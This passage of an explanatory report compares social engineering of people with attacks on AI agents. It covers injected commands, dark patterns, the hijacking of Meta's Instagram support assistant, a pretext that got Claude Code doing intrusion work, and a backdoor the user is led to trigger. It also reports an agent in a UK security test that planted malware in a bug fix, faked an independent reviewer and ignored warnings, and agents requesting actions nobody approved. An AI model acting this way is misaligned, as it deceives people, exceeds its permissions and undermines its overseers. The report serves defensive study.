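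Their own results don't fit complete independence. Models' success rates in the two sets of runs correlate at r = 0.65 across the 11 models in Chinese and r = 0.80 across the ten in English, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the two abilities were unrelated and the runs measured them separately, we would expect no correlation. These figures are imprecise because there are so few models. The 95% confidence interval for the Chinese correlation is about 0.1 to 0.9.

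The correlation doesn't prove that the abilities are the same, either. Both sets of runs contained the false story, so a model that believed such stories would tend to do badly in both, however well it resisted commands. SEA has no third set of runs with injected commands but no false story, which would be needed to separate the two abilities.

A simple calculation shows why this gap can't be filled from the published figures. Suppose the story works with probability *s* and the commands work with probability *i*, each independently of the other. The attack succeeds if at least one of them works, so the combined success rate is

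*c* = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *i*)

For GPT-5.4, *s* is 0.181 and *c* is 0.688, so *i* would be about 0.62. For Opus 4.6, *s* is 0.350 and *c* is 0.156, so *i* would be −0.30, which is impossible for a probability. The commands must have changed how Opus 4.6 responded to the story, probably by making it more likely to treat the whole conversation as suspicious. This interaction means that the two defences are not independent.

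The best evidence that false stories and injected commands exploit partly separate weaknesses comes from a change to GPT-5.4's instructions. He and colleagues added five safety rules, including one to verify a requester's identity before every payment. The rules reduced the success rate of false stories alone from 18.1% to 0.6%, but when the attacker added commands, the rate fell only from 68.8% to 45.0%. The large remaining weakness to injected commands fits David C's view that models have a flaw beyond poor judgement.

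### People and agents on the same web pages

None of these experiments tested people and models on the same deception. Researchers have made that comparison with dark patterns, because people and agents can shop on the same website. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested people and six agents on 600 artificial pages and saved copies of 100 real ones. Each page had a dark pattern that a careful user could avoid, such as an expensive delivery option selected by default.

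On the artificial pages, people fell for 31.0% of the dark patterns, and the agents fell for between 59.6% and 78.5%. Task difficulty doesn't explain the agents' failures, because on versions of the same pages without the dark patterns, they completed nearly every task and never took the unwanted action.

If people and agents share a weakness, they should also fail in similar places. The table compares people's results with the average for the six agents on the artificial pages.

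| Type of dark pattern | People deceived | Agents deceived, average |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking: adding costs or products without clear consent | 54.5% | 70% |
| Urgency: countdowns and claims of low stock | 22.7% | 69% |
| Misdirection: confusing wording or layout | 23.3% | 55% |
| Social proof: reviews and claims of popularity | 17.7% | 86% |
| Obstruction: making the user's choice harder to reach | 44.0% | 94% |
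| Forced action: presenting an unwanted step as necessary | 33.8% | 62% |

The two columns barely correlate (r = 0.18). People resisted social proof best, while agents did worse on it than on anything except obstruction. Cuvin and colleagues suspect that agents fall for social cues because training makes them follow instructions so readily. They also found that larger models and models that reasoned longer were more susceptible, although none of the models they tested is current.

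The artificial pages may exaggerate the gap between people and agents. To make them, the researchers had an AI system generate a dark pattern, tested it on an agent, and used the result to make the next version harder. This selected for designs that fool agents, with no comparable process for people. The copies of real pages mostly avoid this problem. On those, the gap was smaller but still large, with people falling for 33.4% of the dark patterns and agents for between 55.0% and 71.4%.

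*SusBench*, by contrast, found that people and agents fell for similar dark patterns. It inserted the patterns into 55 live consumer websites, and most of the 29 human participants didn't notice the changes. People and agents both avoided fewer than half of the pre-selected options, trick wordings and hidden details, but more than 85% of the fake social proof.

People resisted social proof about equally well in both studies, while agents resisted it in one and were usually swayed by it in the other. An agent's susceptibility seems to depend heavily on its model, its software and the exact form of the page, so an average across agents is of little use. A theory that models absorb human conformity from their training text would have to explain both results.

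*When Bots Take the Bait* also used websites to test the effect of particular words, though without human participants. It tested 500 deceptive pages on agents built with five software frameworks, all running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agents took the harmful action 67.5% of the time. When the researchers removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from pages that imitated trusted organisations, the success rate of those attacks fell by 14.3% but stayed above 60%.

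In another test on the same agents, a course registration form ended with an unsafe extra step. The agents completed that step 55.0% of the time when no reason was given for it, and 78.4% of the time when it was described as necessary to finish registering. Both tests show that words that might sway a person also sway an agent. But most of the failures occurred without those words. Much of the problem seems to be that the agents followed whatever instructions were on a page.

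The type of harm matters at least as much as the wording. In *ScamWorld* (2026), fraudulent websites deceived six agents in 11% to 35% of attempts. The agents complied with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet. In SEA, GLM-5 sent its user's supposed mother at least ¥5,000, then declined to open a link that asked for payment credentials, explaining that hospitals don't handle insurance that way. Developers may have trained models to protect passwords more carefully than money.

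*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) makes a comparison between people and AI agents that is best ignored. It sets human failure rates of about 9% to 20% in phishing simulations beside rates above 97% for AI email agents. The agents failed that often only with standing instructions that the researchers had optimised to make them fail, and employers don't give staff equivalent instructions.

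### Similar behaviour and a shared cause

The experiments leave little doubt that social cues can change what models do, but they are much weaker evidence that people and models respond for the same reason. Meincke and colleagues' explanation suggests an indirect connection between the two. A person may obey a police officer out of fear or respect. A model trained on many accounts of people obeying the police may learn that compliance usually follows a police order, without having anything that functions like fear. Human psychology would then explain why the pattern is in the training text, but the model could apply it in situations where no person would.

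When an attacker posed as the user's mother, GLM-5 answered as if it were her son, although its instructions described it as the user's AI assistant. It comforted her, told her it was on its way, and later said it had reached the hospital and was looking for somewhere to park. These messages suggest that the model had taken on the role the attacker's story required, though its payments alone could be mistaken for those of a panicked relative. A human assistant deceived by the same story would probably have called the son.

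Agents also often mention a danger and then ignore it. In 45% of the cases where *ScamWorld*'s agents were deceived, they had first named a risk specific to the website. The Arup employee also suspected phishing before joining the video call, but paid only after the attackers supplied more evidence. An agent may carry on with the task without further evidence. The 45% figure covers only the failures, so it doesn't show how often naming a risk led an agent to stop.

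The clearest evidence that persuasion works on models and people for different reasons comes from attacks that use the form of persuasion without its content. The forged reasoning in Ye and colleagues' experiments worked because its style made it pass for the model's own thoughts, almost regardless of whether the argument made sense. Poor arguments sometimes persuade people too, but not because people mistake them for their own thoughts.

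SEA's results in two languages are harder to interpret. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 18.1% of the Chinese tasks and 43.1% of the English ones, while attacks on MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 58.1% of the Chinese tasks and 39.4% of the English ones. A stable susceptibility to pressure, like a gullible person's, probably would not vary so much with the language, or in opposite directions for different models. However, He and colleagues wrote separate scripts for each language to suit local customs, so the stories differed as well as the language.

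Research on human persuasion is a good source of attacks to test on an agent, but a poor guide to which ones will work, because social proof hardly affected agents in one study and deceived them most of the time in another. Measures that make people more sceptical, such as staff training, may also have no equivalent effect on a model. For example, the rules that taught GPT-5.4 to distrust someone posing as a relative also increased its refusals of honest requests in Chinese from 45% to 55%, and still left it vulnerable to commands that no relative would send.

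## The same request made to human and AI help desks

Persuasion experiments rarely test the same deception on both people and AI models, but criminals have come close to doing so. Part of a help desk's job is to let people back into accounts they can no longer open. Someone who has lost a password has to prove their identity another way, so an impostor only has to get past that alternative check. Attackers posing as locked-out users have long asked company support staff to restore access. In spring 2026 they made the same request to an AI support tool run by Meta, the owner of Instagram.

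### Support staff who let strangers in

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, gave the most detailed account of such a call in its July 2025 complaint in a California court against Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 a criminal phoned the desk posing as an employee and said he had no password and couldn't connect, and that the support agent gave him one. It alleges that the desk also reset the employee's multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login step that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, at the caller's request. Clorox says the caller then got into an IT security employee's account in much the same way.

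Clorox says its procedure required agents to send callers to a self-service tool and, if that didn't work, to ask for a user name and the name of the caller's manager before resetting anything. It quotes transcripts in which it says the agents asked for neither, and puts its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept. Transcripts are better evidence than most victims can offer, but Clorox chose the extracts and is suing for damages.

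The British retailer Marks and Spencer has disclosed less. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that attackers had got in on 17 April by impersonating someone, and that the route involved a third party. He stressed that they had presented the person's details rather than simply asking for a new password, but he did not say what questions they had to answer. News reports described a password reset by a help desk. Tata Consultancy Services provided help-desk support to the retailer, but Norman did not name it, and Tata said that the attackers had not compromised its systems or users. Marks and Spencer expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and other savings.

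The evidence is weakest for the most famous case, the attack on the casino company MGM Resorts in September 2023. The story that a ten-minute call to the help desk was enough to get in comes from vx-underground, a group that collects malware, which attributed it to the criminals. MGM told investors the following month that the attack had cost it about $100 million in earnings, but it did not explain how the attackers got in, and nobody outside the investigation can tell what the help desk checked. The story is still plausible, because less than two weeks before the attack became public, Okta, which supplied MGM's login system, had warned that callers were persuading support staff at several American companies to reset MFA for powerful accounts.

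These cases suggest two different failures. If Clorox is right, the help desk had a check and its staff skipped it. At Marks and Spencer, an impostor with someone else's details may well have passed whatever check there was.

### What attackers asked Meta's assistant to do

Meta began offering its AI support assistant worldwide in March, promising to resolve account problems "from start to finish" (Meta, 2026). The assistant could reset passwords and change profile settings on Facebook, and Meta planned to extend these actions to Instagram. It had also begun helping people locked out of either service, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. Meta's product page also lists changing a user's contact information among the assistant's tasks.

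Meta had a reason to automate this work. Krebs, a security journalist, quotes another blog that called Instagram's human support notoriously poor and said recoveries could take weeks. Meta says its new automated agents increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in 2025, according to Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*.

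Krebs (2026) uses a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram to reconstruct the steps of the takeovers. The attacker first used a VPN, which disguises where an internet connection comes from, to appear to be near the account owner's home. He started a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. After the attacker entered the code in the chat, the assistant offered him a button to reset the password. *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* (Paganini, 2026) reports that TechCrunch confirmed the code had reached the mailbox shown in the video.

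The system ran checks, but they did not establish that the attacker owned the account. The code proved only that he could read mail at an address he had just supplied, and the apparent location showed only that he knew roughly where the owner lived. Meta's announcement in March had described an AI system that stopped a takeover by noticing a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. The attackers faked their location to avoid the first of these signals.

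Multi-factor authentication (MFA) stopped the attackers. A reset link replaces the password, but an account with MFA also requires a code from the owner's phone or an app, which the attackers didn't have. The hackers said their method failed on accounts with MFA, but The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that they bypassed the protection entirely, and CPO Magazine reports that some victims believed the same. According to a 10 June correction to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), attackers could trigger password resets on protected accounts but could not take them over. This probably explains the conflicting reports, since an owner who received an unexpected reset message might easily have assumed the account had been taken over.

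Meta's assistant was safer than Clorox's help desk in how it handled MFA. Clorox alleges that help desk staff reset the employees' MFA as well as their passwords, which removed the protection that saved many Instagram users. Meta's assistant apparently either could not switch MFA off or did not do so.

### How many accounts, and for how long

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give Meta's official total of 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. That total is closer to a maximum, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* treats it as a minimum. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, Meta counted accounts where someone had reset the password through the tool, the owner had no MFA, and an outsider had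 probably logged in. Some of the people who reset passwords may have been the real owners. Meta attached the same warning to its count of 37 users in Nebraska.

Isaac and Tan saw internal Meta documents with a larger figure of about 34,000 affected accounts, of which hackers breached 20,000. MFA may explain much of that gap, though Isaac and Tan give no breakdown. The hackers changed the user names on more than 3,500 accounts. Short user names are valuable to resellers, so many of the thefts were probably for profit. Other hijackers posted propaganda, including on the account of a senior official in the US Space Force. The Obama White House account is usually listed as a victim too, but Meta disputes that hackers took it this way, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

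The starting date is also uncertain. Engadget relays a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March, several weeks before the date in Meta's notice.

Meta says in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks. It also cancelled every outstanding reset link from the faulty route and made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other services.

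Meta spokesman Andy Stone announced on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem, but The Next Web reports that more users lost their accounts the next day and that hackers on Telegram claimed the method still worked. Android Authority reports that some users claimed Meta had closed only the visible route and left the underlying system open. These claims are hard to assess because people can take days to notice that they have lost an account. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that victims found no way to reach a human for help, and one user quoted by CPO Magazine spent six hours trying.

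The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw show that Meta decided to leave all its AI products running and pause only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. This is consistent with the letter if that experiment was the disabled tool, which seems likely but isn't certain.

### Whether the model was at fault

Meta blames ordinary software. Stone said that some internal checks had failed but that this "wasn't due to the AI agent itself". According to the letter to Nebraska, a separate piece of code should have compared the address in each request with the one on file and rejected any that didn't match, but because of a bug it sent the reset link anyway. If this is right, the model's judgement hardly mattered, because a plain web form connected to the same code would have given away the same accounts.

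Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, also doubts that the model was tricked in any interesting sense. He writes that the attack hardly qualifies as prompt injection, and he criticises Meta for connecting a chatbot to a system that let it skip through the whole recovery process. His judgement fits the known facts. The attacker in the video asked for a service that the assistant existed to provide, without hiding text, forging a conversation or trying to override the developer's instructions. The attack was barely social engineering either, since his only lie was the implied claim to own the account. He did not invent an emergency, pose as someone with authority or try to be liked.

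The closest precedent is Hardy's compiler. At Meta, too, an outsider named something he had no right to touch, in this case an account, and the system acted on the assistant's authority without checking the outsider's. Bradbury (2026), in *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers*, calls the case a confused deputy and warns that fixing this exploit doesn't fix the general problem.

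Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, puts more of the blame on the model. He accepts that Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but argues that nobody can block the many others as a class and that chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for account recovery. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, takes a similar view in Krebs's report and compares eager chatbots with the human support workers whom attackers already manipulate.

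Schneier's claim is too strong for the fault that Meta describes. If ordinary code refuses to send a reset link anywhere except the address on file, the attacker's wording doesn't matter. One reader of Schneier's post proposed this rule and added that the assistant should never handle reset codes, so that it couldn't pass one on even if the rule failed. Together these measures would block a large class of tactics, since every attempt to talk the assistant into sending a stranger a link would fail.

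Schneier's claim is stronger for a case the repaired check can't settle. Some people really have lost access to the email address on file, perhaps because it belonged to a former employer, and the strict rule locks them out along with the impostors. To help them, someone has to weigh other evidence and decide whether to trust a new address, and an attacker will claim to be in the same position. A model that makes this decision can be wrong in all the ways Schneier fears, but a clerk can be wrong in the same ways, which is why human help desks became such useful targets.

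Meta also has an interest in blaming a bug. Isaac and Tan note that in the same weeks it introduced an AI agent that other businesses can use for appointments and transactions, and a fault in one piece of code is easier to explain to those customers than a fault in the model. Meta has not released the assistant's instructions or its conversations with the attackers, so outsiders can't tell whether the assistant was ever given the address on file or instructed to compare it with the one supplied. If it was instructed to compare them and didn't, the model failed as well as the code, and the description "worked properly" is generous.

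### Whether a clerk would have done better

The Next Web asserts, without offering evidence, that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing the address. If Clorox's transcripts are representative, some agents don't verify identity. Whether an agent does depends mostly on what she can see and which check she thinks is her job.

Suppose the clerk has a form with boxes for the user name and email address. Her employer has told her that the system handles verification, so she believes it will reject an address that isn't on file. She types in what the caller gives her, and the system sends the link to the attacker. She has made no error of judgement, because she relied on what her employer told her. With the powers and the bug that Meta describes, a careful clerk would have failed as often as the assistant.

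Now suppose the clerk can see the address on file. A caller who gives a different one has to explain why, and she may become suspicious, ask a question or consult a supervisor. The impostor at Marks and Spencer apparently came prepared for such questions. The attacker in the Instagram video needed only a username and a plausible location. An attentive clerk would probably have stopped many of the people who were copying his method from Telegram, but fewer of the professionals.

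Telephone calls would also have slowed the attackers down. Meta's assistant typically responds in under five seconds. If each call to a clerk took ten minutes (an invented figure), 20,225 takeovers would have required about 3,400 hours on the telephone, even if every call had succeeded. This is a difference in effort, like the one between handmade and automated phishing emails. The extra time would not have mattered much to someone after a single user name worth thousands of dollars.

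Staff can be bribed, unlike the AI assistant. According to The Next Web, thieves before this attack sometimes stole valuable usernames by bribing phone company employees to transfer the victim's number to them. An attacker can still bribe the people who configure the assistant, however.

Neither Meta nor its critics have published how often Instagram's human support staff gave accounts to impostors when they did this work, a figure that would settle the comparison. The 30% rise in recoveries shows a benefit of automation but does not measure how many recoveries were wrongful.

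### One mistake in every copy

Even if a clerk and a model were equally easy to fool, the consequences would differ, because a company employs many different clerks but usually runs many copies of the same model. Paganini points out that an AI system can repeat a single mistake thousands of times without detecting a problem or asking a supervisor for help.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has 1,000 clerks, and any script an attacker might use has a 2% chance of fooling each of them, independently of the others. An attacker who tries one script on all of them will fool about 20. Another company has 1,000 copies of one model. Here 2% of all possible scripts fool the model, and a script that fools one copy fools every copy. The average number fooled is again 20, but an attacker with one untested script has a 2% chance of fooling all 1,000 copies and a 98% chance of fooling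 none.

Rehearsal then changes the average. Suppose the attacker can try 100 independent scripts in private before using one. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. He can then use that script on every copy.

| Invented example | Average number fooled | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| One script, 1,000 clerks | 20 | Between about 11 and 29 clerks fail |
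| One untested script, 1,000 copies of a model | 20 | No copy fails (98%), or all do (2%) |
| Best of 100 rehearsed scripts, 1,000 copies of a model | About 867 | All copies fail (87%), or none does (13%) |

An attacker who calls 100 clerks also has an 87% chance of fooling at least one. But this gives him only one success and, in this example, teaches him nothing about the next clerk. The other 99 have also heard a suspicious request and might report it. Rehearsing against a support assistant may not create such witnesses, because the attacker can practise on his own account, where asking for a reset is legitimate.

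The calculation assumes that the scripts are independent, which they rarely are. If the 100 scripts are ten ideas, each reworded ten times, and the rewording never changes the result, the chance of finding one that works falls to about 18%. A model's output also varies, because software usually chooses each token partly at random. OpenAI's example email worked in half of its tests. A script with that success rate would work on about half of the 1,000 copies at the first attempt, although the attacker could try the others again.

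Copies of a model don't always behave alike. Two companies may give the same model different instructions, tools and checks, so a script that gets an attacker into accounts at one company may fail at the other. A new version can also resist old attacks, as Gemini 3 Pro did with many that had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences help keep an attack on one company's customers from working on another's. They did little to protect Instagram's users, who all depended on one company's recovery system.

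Human help desks share failures too. If the rule is to ask for the manager's name, anyone who has found that name can satisfy every clerk who follows the rule. Okta's warning in 2023 described the same approach working at several companies, so a script that fools one person can evidently fool others. It is therefore an exaggeration to treat the 1,000 clerks as independent, as it is to treat the 1,000 copies as identical.

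The Instagram takeovers illustrate a shared failure, but not necessarily one in a model. If Meta's explanation is right, the common fault was code that did not compare email addresses, and any other model or human clerk using that code would also have sent the links.

A shared fault is also easier to repair. Meta could in principle close the route for every attacker at once by turning off one tool and cancelling its links. An employer can order all its clerks to stop resetting passwords just as quickly, but it can't be sure that each of them will follow a new rule when resets resume. But a fast repair helps only once someone has noticed the fault. The attackers took an average of up to 450 accounts a day between 17 April and 31 May, and Meta says it discovered the problem on the same day that, according to Krebs, word of the method began to spread on Telegram.

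## Attacks that pass through both people and AI systems

The attackers who called company help desks deceived people, and those who took over Instagram accounts used an AI assistant. Some attacks involve both people and AI systems. A manipulated model may harm other people, or a person may complete an attack that began with the model. Often these are two familiar attacks in a row, but sometimes the combination achieves something neither could alone.

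### A false employer for Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

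Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the hackers told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping to test defences. The story was believable because companies do pay outsiders to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. The hackers also built software that divided each break-in into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or trying a password, and gave these to separate copies of Claude.

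Anthropic describes this as "social engineering" of the model, and the same lie might well fool a human security tester. But the hackers wanted Claude's labour, and it had no access to the victims' networks for them to misuse, so it was not a confused deputy.

According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, estimated in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the campaign would have taken about ten people without Claude.

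Hackers could already break into networks, and users could already jailbreak models. In this campaign, the hackers combined the two, using one false story to get most of the labour they needed. To get the same work from ten human contractors, they would have had to deceive all ten, and any of them might have asked to see the client's contract.

Critics have mostly questioned how much Claude did, not whether the hackers lied to it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were standard and that defenders can already detect them. He also complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations could use to check whether the same hackers had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with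 disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had stepped in.

The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several per second. That is good evidence that software was issuing the commands. But the figure seems to cover only running the attacks, not building the software that organised them. People did that work, which Klein called the hardest part.

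Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The hackers, who had deceived Claude into helping them, therefore had to check its claims. Murray (2025) suggests in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that these errors may explain why so few of the break-ins succeeded.

Anthropic has not published the hackers' instructions to Claude, so outsiders can't judge how elaborate the lie had to be. Claude Code refused when Murray asked it directly for a hacking program, which suggests that the hackers needed some pretext.

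### When the assistant misleads its own user

An attacker can also reach a person by manipulating the AI assistant they use. For example, a phishing email led Microsoft 365 Copilot to prompt its user to click a link that contained stolen data.

People judge a stranger's email partly by who sent it, whether they were expecting it, and whether the request is unusual. These checks are much less useful against a bad suggestion from an assistant, because the user started the conversation, the suggestion concerns the user's task, and the assistant's earlier answers were probably helpful. If something goes wrong, the user may assume the assistant made an ordinary mistake.

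*The Invitation Trap* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this trust. The attacker first plants a backdoor in the model, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Most backdoors stay inactive until someone enters the trigger, but this one leads the user to enter it. The assistant answers a question properly, then offers a next step, such as improving the user's program with a particular tool. If the user accepts, the assistant's next answer contains harmful content, such as false information or code that deletes files. If the user complains, the assistant apologises and blames a hallucination.

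To estimate how often users would accept, the researchers had a language model play 200 people asking for help with programming. These simulated users accepted 78.9% of the time within five turns. In separate tests, a backdoored version of the model DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the harmful output in 92.7% of the cases where it was supposed to. Multiplying the two gives what Wang and colleagues call the effective success rate:

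0.789 × 0.927 ≈ 0.731, or 73.1%

When the assistant made no suggestion, only 22.0% of the simulated users happened to enter the trigger.

The 73.1% is weak evidence about real people because the simulated users behaved according to personalities the study gave them. "Experts", designed to be sceptical but moderately curious, accepted more often (79.1%) than "generalists" with little curiosity (57.6%). The figure also counts harmful answers rather than actual harm, since the study did not test whether anyone would run the code or believe the advice.

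Better evidence comes from 2,958 real ChatGPT conversations in which the model had suggested something specific. Nearly half the users accepted the suggestion. These suggestions were ordinary, but the attacker's suggestion looks ordinary too, so the result is a reasonable guide to how often people would accept it.

Planting the backdoor may be harder. Wang and colleagues planted it by adding examples of the behaviour to the model's prompt, but this failed on GPT-5.1. Nearly half of the attempts to make Qwen-3.5-Plus supply file-deleting code also failed, but it gave false information 98% of the time.

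Getting the user to trigger the attack also makes the backdoor harder to find, because someone who tests the assistant but declines its suggestions will see only good answers.

### An agent that invented a reviewer

In July 2026, an agent tried to deceive people although nobody had told it to. At the time, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could break into a simulated company network. AISI described the incident in its *Incident Report* that August.

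AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber attacks. It did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering. In ten of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found an unrelated open-source project. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent planned to add malware to the project and wait for an automatic update to carry it into the simulated network. Outsiders can propose changes to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve them. The agent submitted a working bug fix with malware hidden inside.

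When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It then posed as another user, with a second account, and said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Willison reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, which shows that it planned to wait a few minutes before the second message so that it would look independent. The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". It also wrote to the project's two maintainers under invented identities.

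A maintainer refused the change after an effort of about 34 hours. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The agent tried to persuade people with a helpful bug fix and a friendly reviewer. In the same campaign, it targeted AI coding tools by hiding instructions in a comment that software could read but people would not see on the web page. A suspicious user ran the code from these instructions in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

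The Hacker News warns against treating the counts of 17 and two actions as rates for the two models, especially since one agent was responsible for most of the 17. It is fairer to compare the share of runs with unsanctioned action, which was 21% for Mythos 5 (nine of 43) and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (one of 35). Even this comparison is uncertain, because faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution, and these may not have affected both models equally.

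Willison found it unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no filters had attacked real targets. Open access explains how the agent could reach real people, but not why it lied to them. AISI says deception emerged as a way to complete a difficult task. It adds that faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also took unsanctioned action in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

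iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent's reasoning described GitHub, which hosts the project, as probably real, but that the agent apparently still concluded the project's developers were part of the test.

Later tests weaken this excuse. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people with no connection to the exercise. The model often acknowledged that it could harm them and carried on. Anthropic also replayed the original run from a point partway through. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Because every replay started from the same point, the 83% does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would do this in a new test. But the gap between the models suggests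 that open internet access was not the only cause.

Social engineering normally begins with someone who wants something from the victim. Here, the people who set the task had no interest in the project, and the agent chose deception as a way to complete it. The maintainers would have had little reason to expect an attack, since nobody stood to gain from one.

### One false claim among twelve agents

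The agent tried to make one opinion look like two by posting from a second account. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested whether such apparent agreement influences other agents. His earlier experiments had one adversary targeting one coordinating agent. In the new ones, he followed false claims through a network of 12 honest agents that researched, checked and published briefs about fictional events or supplies.

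A separate agent wrote the misleading material, and software passed it to one of the researchers. The honest agents then did their usual work, which could include repeating the false claims. All of them ran on Qwen3-4B, as in the earlier experiments. Boots counted 1,080 simulated trials, though many were continuations of the same starting situation.

To test the effect of apparent agreement, he showed a coordinator three reports that made the same false claim. When all three came from one publisher, the coordinator accepted the claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases (75.0%). When they came from several publishers who all relied on the same unsupported source, it did so in 47 of 60 (78.3%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

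This doesn't show that agents can resist apparent agreement. In the briefs about events, the coordinator accepted the false claim every time even with one publisher, so extra publishers could not have made it do worse.

Allowing the agents to publish reports where others could read them also made no measurable difference. With or without publication, 40.0% of the agents that had not received the original material broke a rule about evidence or permission. However, the agents could pass work to each other privately in both versions, so false claims could spread without being published. Of the 90 published reports, 21 presented false information as verified, and these stayed available for other agents to use.

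The clearest result came when Boots sent all 12 agents a correction. When it named only the original source, 14.4% of their decisions remained wrong. When it also listed the reports that depended on that source, 8.1% remained wrong, and the agents corrected 36 of 63 faulty reports instead of 16. One likely reason is that an agent that has read only a summary may not apply a warning about the source to that summary. The longer notice could also have helped in some other way.

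Correcting the facts did not stop the agents from trying to exceed their permissions. In every version with misleading reports, the coordinators in all 90 cases requested actions the user had not approved, even when Boots reminded them what the user had allowed. Software outside the models blocked every request.

A false claim passing through the network gains the apparent support of agents that are honestly doing their jobs, which the attacker can't provide directly. This isn't peculiar to machines, since rumours spread through an office in much the same way. The study can't show how much of the trouble the attacker caused, because the agents also made many mistakes without one. In 70 trial runs without an attacker, only 38 networks met Boots's original standard for completing the task safely.

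### Asking a person to approve

Companies can require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. This can stop a misled agent before it does harm, but it also gives the attacker a person to deceive.

Suppose the accounts agent needs an employee's approval before it changes a supplier's bank details. It receives the false email, treats it as genuine, and sends her a request saying that the supplier has switched banks and the finance director has agreed to the change. She sees only a tidy summary from her company's own software, so she can't notice any odd address or clumsy wording in the email. The attacker's story now reaches her through a source she trusts.

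The open-source maintainer was in a better position because they could read the proposed code and a bystander had pointed out what it did. The employee would have a similar advantage if the request showed her the new account number and the original email. But even with this evidence, one person can miss something. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that the AISI case led security specialists to warn against approval processes that depend on a single person's judgement.

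The hackers behind GTG-1002 had a problem similar to the employee's. They might spend only a few minutes deciding whether to approve an attack, using a report that Claude had written and might have partly invented.

In Anthropic's study of people reviewing a coding agent's actions, about 86% did not refuse a clearly dangerous command. This gives some idea of how often approval fails, but the study did not test requests from an agent that an attacker had misled. A persuasive explanation might have led even more people to approve, while people protecting their own company's money might have been more careful.

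Requiring an agent to get human approval can make attacks more likely to succeed, because the agent may start asking about doubtful emails it would otherwise have refused. Suppose an attacker sends 100 false emails to an agent that, without an approval step, would act on five and refuse the rest. If the agent asks only about those five, and people approve 86% of its requests, about four attacks succeed. If it also asks about 20 of the emails it would have refused, people approve 86% of 25 requests, and about 22 attacks succeed.

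The result depends on what the employee checks. A call to the supplier can expose the lie however convincing the agent's summary is.

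## Where the recorded losses fall
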